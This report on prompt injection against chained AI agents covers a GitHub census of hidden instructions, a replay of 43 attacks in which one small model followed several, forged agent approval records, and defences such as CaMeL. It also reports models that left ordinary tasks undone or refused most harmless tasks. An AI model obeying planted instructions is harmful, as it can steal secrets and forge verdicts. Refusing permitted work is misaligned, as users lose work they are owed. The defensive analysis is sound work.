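Hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September. Most of the rise came from projects coordinating their own agents, which accounted for 1.9 per million in June and 10.1 in September. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, including the eleven copies of the bait issue, then five in July, eight in August and four in September.

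Agents in these projects use hidden comments to hand off work. An agent might record that it has claimed a task, finished a review or approved a change, and another agent or script reads the record and acts on it. But anyone who can post in the public thread can type the same text. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such records, in ten projects, that noted an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. If the agent or script reading the record does not check who posted it, an outsider could approve their own change.

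This remains a possibility, because the researchers did not examine whether the projects' software checks the author, and they saw no attack that copied a record a project really used. The closest was an issue in a Microsoft repository, written to look like an internal note to the triage agent in a format the attacker had invented. The practice is probably more common than the census suggests, because almost half of the coordinating texts were in comments, and by August 2026 the archive that supplied the comments held only about 2% of GitHub's issues.

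### Replaying the 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving each one to five models offline. They gave each model four imitation tools and instructions typical of the agent under attack, such as a triage agent or a code reviewer. They recorded which tools the model tried to call but ran none of them. They tested each model on every item twice, once with the hidden comments and once without, for 430 runs in all.

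| Model | Followed the attack (of 43) | Pointed it out | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed 19% of the attacks, one of them only in part. It followed four of the eight attacks meant to forge a verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets, but none of the side jobs. Eleven of the side jobs were the same text, the bait issue, so 19% somewhat understates the share of different attacks that worked. Counting the bait issue once gives eight of 33, or 24%.

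No model followed an attack once the hidden comments were removed. The test's design partly guaranteed this result, because the attack was in the comments and the researchers counted an action as obedience only if the model did not also take it without the comments. The result confirms that the hidden text caused Luna's behaviour, but it doesn't show how models respond to attacks in visible text, which would remain after the comments were removed.

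Claude Opus 5.5 resisted by returning nothing in 22 of 43 runs, which also left the ordinary task undone. It returned nothing in six runs even when the comments had been removed. On GitHub this may only delay the attacker's own issue, but in a chain that reads many suppliers' files for one report, one hostile file could stop the report.

### One attempt and many attempts

The four models that scored zero in the table may still be vulnerable. Each model gave only one response per attack, so an attack that needed several steps had only one in which to succeed. If the 33 different texts were independent trials, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The attackers had also written their texts for whatever model the project was running at the time, and could not adapt them to these five.

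An attacker who fails can also try again, since anyone can open a second issue. In one case in the census, the attacker sent the same request twice, disguising its characters the second time, apparently to get past a filter.

The offline test could also overstate the danger, because a real project may limit the agent's tools or filter its input. The test shows that some attacks already on GitHub can mislead a current model, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do so in live jobs.

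### The cheapest model at the front

Because a triage agent runs on every new issue and an intent classifier on every customer message, companies have good reason to use a cheap, fast model in the first stage and keep the expensive one for difficult work. But the first stage is also the one that reads strangers' text in full. Luna followed the attacker's instructions in eight attacks. Seven of these targeted triage agents, and in four of them Luna applied the labels the attacker wanted. A stronger model later in the chain cannot correct such a label if it never receives the original text.

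The census itself used a chain of this design. Luna screened first, and Terra received only what Luna flagged. Nakibly and Babo marked the hidden text as data and told both models never to follow it. But an attack that Luna missed, or that caused it to report nothing, would not have reached Terra or a person. The researchers acknowledge that they could not recover missed items, and they do not estimate how many there were.

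A cheap model can still resist attacks. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, followed none of the attacks and still completed nearly all of its tasks. The other small model tested resisted poorly. Two small models are too few to support a rule about size, but the difference between them supports checking the particular model that a company plans to put first in the chain.

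### Web pages, job applications and criminal tools

Document chains read material from many places besides GitHub. Earlier research that Nakibly and Babo cite found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or 13 per million pages, a rate close to GitHub's. The motives were mixed too, including disruption, protecting content from AI and managing reputations. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched a collection of two to three billion web pages a month and saw malicious attempts rise between late 2025 and early 2026.

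Another study cited in the census found hidden injections in about 1% of CVs, hundreds of times the rate on web pages. At that rate, a company that receives 500 applications would expect about five to contain hidden instructions. An applicant can guess that a model will read the CV, and gains directly if the model follows the hidden instructions. Suppliers have a similar incentive when a chain compares their bids, although no one appears to have counted injections in bids.

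In August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were also developing tools for the technique. In *Notes from Underground*, the security company Proofpoint describes sellers on closed criminal forums who offer software that produces emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can appear in the recipient's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings might read it even if nobody has opened it.

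The advertisements don't show that these tools work. In one of the PDF files, the hidden text was in a part that Proofpoint doubted an agent would process. Proofpoint reports no victims of the tools and says that most published accounts of prompt injection still come from research. It suspects that criminals have been slow to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. Criminals may change their methods as more companies connect models to their mailboxes. The phishing emails that Barracuda described in October already combined a lure for the reader with instructions for the reader's AI assistant.

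### Ordinary crime on the same platform

On 1 September 2026, someone attacked public repositories with hidden comments that resembled prompt injection but did not need a model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's account of the campaign, which Radware discovered. The attacker posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments in 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Each contained a command that would run only if the project's automated job pasted the text directly into its own code. Google's developers had guarded against this older fault in the Gemini CLI job. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but could not tell whether they altered any code.

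The census excludes attacks of this kind, and its researchers removed 30 by hand. A company that finds a hidden command in an issue therefore cannot assume its model was the target. Making the model more resistant would not have protected the two projects where the commands ran.

A much larger campaign, which Aikido named wfx-loot, began on 10 November. The attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to add a secret-stealing script to projects' automated jobs, then removed traces within a minute. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*, Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories in which those accounts opened a test pull request. The script ran and sent out secrets in more than 1,800 of those repositories. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later put the totals at over 66,000 repositories and about 1,970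 confirmed thefts.

About 3% of the repositories that the attacker tested lost credentials, counting only public ones. The script could also work in private repositories, where outside researchers cannot see it. Cybernews reports that some of the stolen tokens had been issued to an app that connects GitHub to the hosting company Fly.io, and that they let the attacker act as the app's users. Drift's tokens had similarly given access to its customers' Salesforce accounts.

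Another campaign with stolen tokens shows how far attempts and losses can differ. The security company Wiz found that attackers it called Gheist had planted secret-stealing jobs in more than 13,500 branches (parallel versions of a project's code). But since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious jobs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*, every public job that Wiz examined was still waiting for approval. The hold did not cover private repositories, where some jobs ran to completion.

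In a few days, wfx-loot produced about 1,970 confirmed thefts, whereas the census found 43 attempts over more than a year, none confirmed to have succeeded. The figures for these campaigns and the census are not directly comparable, because a stolen account can open thousands of pull requests automatically, while several of the attacks on agents had to be prepared individually. The wfx-loot script also searched for tokens to OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI services, so some victims may have had the keys to their own chained-model systems stolen.

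## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

A company cannot stop outsiders from planting hostile text, but it can limit what a model can do after reading it. David C recommends designing systems with such limits because prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The designer should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and then restrict those tools with ordinary code. David C adds that if the company cannot accept the remaining risk, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

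David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule would have blocked the main Now Assist attack, because an agent that had read a low-privileged user's ticket could not then have opened a restricted one. It would also be less convenient, since the administrator would have to look up some records by hand. Giving the agent a proper login is not enough, because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions are authorised.

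### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives companies a test for each stage. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it reads untrustworthy text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If a job needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property is broader than his because it also covers actions that do harm without any data leaving, such as refunds and deletions.

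The table applies the rule to the main stages of the three chains as companies usually build them. Text counts as untrustworthy even after an earlier stage has rewritten it.

| Stage | Reads untrustworthy text | Reaches private data or sensitive systems | Changes something or communicates outside | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise documents | Yes | Yes, the shared mailbox | No | Yes |
| Analyse | Yes, in the summaries | Yes | No | Yes |
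| Email the report | Yes, in the findings | Yes, in the findings | Yes | No |
| Classify intent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Answer customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review code | Yes | Yes, through tokens | Yes | No |

If the company treated the summaries as its own text, the report stage would appear to have only two properties and would wrongly pass.

Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta also warns that the rule does not prevent false statements in an agent's answers, so a chain can follow the rule and still report the wrong price for a packaging contract.

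### Separating reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

The developer can limit the model to **a fixed list of safe actions**. The model matches each request to an action on the list, and ordinary code carries it out without returning the result to the model. A shop's chatbot might be able to send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. An attacker can make the model choose the wrong action but cannot add a new one. The chatbot also has to turn away any reasonable request that the developer did not foresee.

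One defence is to have the model list its tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then blocks any call that isn't on the list. If an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the manager's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can change what the email says. Permitted tools can also be dangerous in combination. An assistant that planned only to find and move files could still move confidential ones to a public drive.

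**One model can read untrusted text while another acts.** A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never receives the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Its answer may be a number or a yes or no, which cannot carry an instruction. If the answer has to be text, ordinary code stores it under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to have the code send the text to an address without seeing it. The quarantined model can still return a false answer, and the stored text can still mislead whoever receives it.

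A company can also give each document its own quarantined reader. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If each reader returns only whether its file is an invoice, an attacker can get a malicious file included but cannot use it to affect how the agent treats the others.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support these designs with ten worked cases and reasoning about what each design allows. They did not measure how many attacks the designs stop or how many ordinary tasks they block.

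### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines planning first with separate models for reading and acting. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
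3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as a delivery date, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on CaMeL, explains.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's rules. A rule might block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

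Hostile text can therefore change a value but cannot add a step to the program. Whether a false value does harm depends on the rules. In one example, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a rule that an email's subject and body must not come from an untrusted source. The rule doesn't cover the recipient's address, which does come from one. A company worried about misdirected email would need another rule for the address.

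Systems complete fewer ordinary tasks when they run CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a central agent delegated work to four specialists. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

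Most of the failures came from planning too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the program could no longer change. In other cases a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued anyway. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code for results it has not seen.

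### What happens at CaMeL's hand-offs

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. They asked a system of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

Every agent was running CaMeL, and the database agent and the central agent both kept the text away from their planning models. But the central agent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model read the hostile instruction and added the outside email to its program, so the data leaked.

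The multi-CaMeL defence splits each hand-off between agents into an instruction and a set of data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data travels separately with its tags and never reaches the receiving agent's planning model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested the repair on office, Slack, banking and travel tasks, with 949 attacked runs for each model and set-up. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

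| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, every attack that got through did so at a hand-off. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

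Most of the defence's cost therefore comes from CaMeL itself, and repairing the hand-offs adds little. For a company that already uses a strong model, however, the measured benefit is also small, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general resistance, since a stronger attacker might adapt to the model. Their tests also used no rules on data, so they show only whether hostile text could change which actions the agents took.

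### The gaps that remain in CaMeL

Hostile text can still influence which of the planned branches a program takes. The interpreter can also miss that a value depends on an untrusted condition and label the value as trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two side channels, or indirect ways to learn private data. In one, an attacker learns something about the data from whether the program stops with an error.

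CaMeL does not try to prevent misleading text. *CapLite* (2026), a similar defence for small models, has the same gap. In one of its examples, an attacker tried to make the agent leak page text by fetching a web address, and the software blocked the fetch because the address was not in the user's request. In another, an attacker used a travel review to try to get a certain sentence into the final answer. This required no tool call, so the software had nothing to block.

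Restricting the quarantined model's answers closes part of this gap. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a defence in which that model can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a list.

### The document chain, redrawn

The packaging contract can be restricted in a similar way. One quarantined model reads the contract and fills in a few typed fields, each of which accepts only a certain kind of value. It also gives the page where it found each value. Ordinary code rejects anything else and attaches the file's name and sender, so this record of the source does not depend on the model.

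| Field | Accepted values | Correct value | What a hostile passage could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A number | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Period | Month, quarter or year | Quarter | Year |
| Later price rise | A percentage | 20 | 0 |

The analysis stage receives these fields and the company's records but none of the supplier's sentences, so an instruction to copy other suppliers' terms into the findings cannot reach it. The supplier's name could also contain an instruction, so the code takes the name from the company's list. The report stage puts the results into a fixed template and sends the report to fixed recipients, and the program that displays it loads no outside content. Together, these changes block planted links and leaks like EchoLeak.

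They do not stop a false figure. Every value in the last column has the right format, but together the values produce the same false saving as before. The page references let an employee go straight to the relevant line of the contract to check a figure. Checking five fields in each of 200 contracts a month, at a minute per field, takes about 17 hours. A company could reduce this by checking only the fields that would change its decision.

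The chain also loses anything that does not fit a field, such as an unusual exclusivity clause. The developer can add a field for unexpected terms and send a contract to a person whenever that field is filled in, but a hostile passage could make the reader leave the field empty. Delay is less of a problem, because the readers can work on many contracts at once.

### The customer-query chain, redrawn

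The redrawn intent classifier returns one label from a fixed list, so a customer cannot use it to pass a sentence to a later stage. The label can still be wrong, so it should determine only which instructions or queue to use and should not authorise a refund.

The answer stage still needs the customer's message to write a useful reply, so it has only the logged-in customer's permissions. The model can propose an action from a short list, such as a return or a refund, and a policy check compares the proposal with the order record and the total already refunded. Even if a malicious message fully controls the model's output, the sender cannot open another customer's account or get money that the rules do not allow.

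A customer service chatbot can make a false promise even without an attacker, as Air Canada's did. The company can insert approved wording for subjects such as fares and refunds, though this makes replies stiffer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a stricter defence against a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. One model call turns the message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message before another call writes the reply. This prevents hostile text from directly affecting the reply, but the second call can't respond to anything the query left out.

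Customers with unusual but legitimate claims have to wait for an employee, because the order record doesn't show, for example, whether a lamp arrived broken. Text submitted through a web form needs the same safeguards as a supplier's contract.

### The code-review chain, redrawn

In the redrawn code chain, the reviewing model runs on a machine that holds no secrets. The model writes its findings to a file, and a separate job that runs only ordinary code checks the file's format and posts the findings with a token that only allows commenting. A small service elsewhere holds the model's API key, forwards calls to the model and limits spending. Project instructions come from the main version of the code, never from the pull request.

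| Change | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secrets on the reviewer's machine | Token theft, as in PromptPwnd | A misleading review | A second job and a forwarding service to maintain |
| Instructions from the main version only | Hostile instruction files | Hostile text in a description or in the code | Developers cannot try out new instructions in a pull request |
| Ordinary code decides on release | A forged or mistaken verdict from the model | A flaw that people and tests also miss | Human approval for each change |
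| No cache or account shared with release jobs | The route from triage to release that Khan showed at Cline | Stolen engineers' tokens, as at LiteLLM | Slower builds |

The release code checks that the tests passed and that a named person approved this exact version. It doesn't use the model's review, so a manipulated review cannot publish anything by itself, although it can still mislead the person who approves the change.

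Typed fields are less useful for code review. For a coding agent that uses an outside library, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model return only a strictly formatted description of the library's functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. A model reviewing code cannot work from such a description because it has to read the code itself.

Human approval also depends on reviewers' time, the scarcest resource in this chain. When the vendor ArmorCode surveyed 200 senior security and technology leaders, 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge (Help Net Security, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, 2026).

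### Filters and model training

Filters and training make a model less likely to be deceived. An attacker facing a filter has to deceive both the detector and the agent's model. Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest filters because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways. Filters stop many careless or copied attacks, but an attacker who can keep trying and adapting will usually get past them. Filters also raise false alarms. A filter that removes hidden comments from an issue before a model receives it is easy to run and avoids most of these drawbacks.

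Companies can add tags that mark outside text as data, and suppliers can train models to give such text less authority. Attack rates without CaMeL ranged from 0% to 36.1%, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. But a model with a low attack rate can be less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks, so it may refuse much less often in ordinary use.

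These measures are worth adding in front of the redrawn chains because they reduce the number of false figures and wrong labels, which typed fields and policy checks let through. They are a poor reason to give a model wider permissions.

### What human approval can and cannot do

Some jobs require outside text to cause an action. For example, an employee may want an assistant to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar. A plan that ignores the email's content cannot do this. The usual solution is to ask the employee to approve the action, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* points out that the attacker can then try to deceive the employee. People who face many approval requests also stop reading them closely (approval fatigue), as many of Claude Code's users did.

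Even an attentive person who approves commands one by one may have too little information to catch an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two attacks that this check would miss. In one, an email draft carries private data in characters the screen does not display. In the other, a coding agent adds a reference to a malicious package without downloading it, and leaves the developer to install it when the program fails to run.

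Human approval works better when employees review fewer requests and can see the facts behind each one. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. If employees spend a minute on each, approval takes nearly 17 hours. If a policy check automatically approves the 900 that match the order records and fall within the limits, employees can spend three minutes on each of the other 100, which takes five hours. The screen should show the amount, the recipient and the order record directly, because a model's explanation of the refund may repeat the attacker's false claims.

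### Testing the whole chain

The job-applicant leak shows why a company has to test its stages together. Each agent passed CaMeL's test for a single agent, and the failure appeared only in the message between two of them. The company also has to test on the real platform where possible, since simulators missed most of the attacks that worked in GitInject.

A company can test its defences by placing harmless marked text everywhere an outsider can write, then recording which stages the text reaches and which actions change. It can also replace each model in turn with a script that does whatever an attacker wants, as in the experiment with the forged approvals, and check what the remaining code still prevents. Both tests should include ordinary tasks, because a chain that refuses everything would also stop every attack. The company should repeat the tests after changing a model, a prompt or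 a permission.

Developers can find some faults before the chain runs. In July 2026, GitHub announced a CodeQL rule that searches JavaScript and TypeScript code for one kind of prompt injection, in which outside text reaches a model's standing instructions (*CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection*). In October, GitHub added a broader scan for AI applications, in public preview. According to ilSoftware.it's *GitHub tratta gli agenti AI come software vulnerabile*, the scan uses a language model to trace how untrusted text could reach a model that has tools or private data. It also looks for leaks of sensitive data and for agents with more power than their task needs.

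The scan's findings are only advisory, so a developer can merge the code anyway. It requires a paid security licence and skips pull requests from forks, which is how most outsiders contribute. It has a separate control in GitHub, so a company that has turned on AI scanning of pull requests may not have turned on this scan. It examines proposed changes, so an old chain may go unchecked until someone edits it.

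OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications helps set priorities for such tests. It ranks prompt injection first and lists excessive agency, meaning too much power or independence, as a separate risk. The separation is useful because a model with needless access to refunds can misuse it by mistake as well as under attack, and removing that access addresses both causes.

After release, logs can reveal attacks that the tests missed. David C expects most attackers to need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. Complete records of what each model read and wrote make an investigation easier but create more copies of customer data. A company can keep the tool calls and their results for a long time and delete the full text much sooner.
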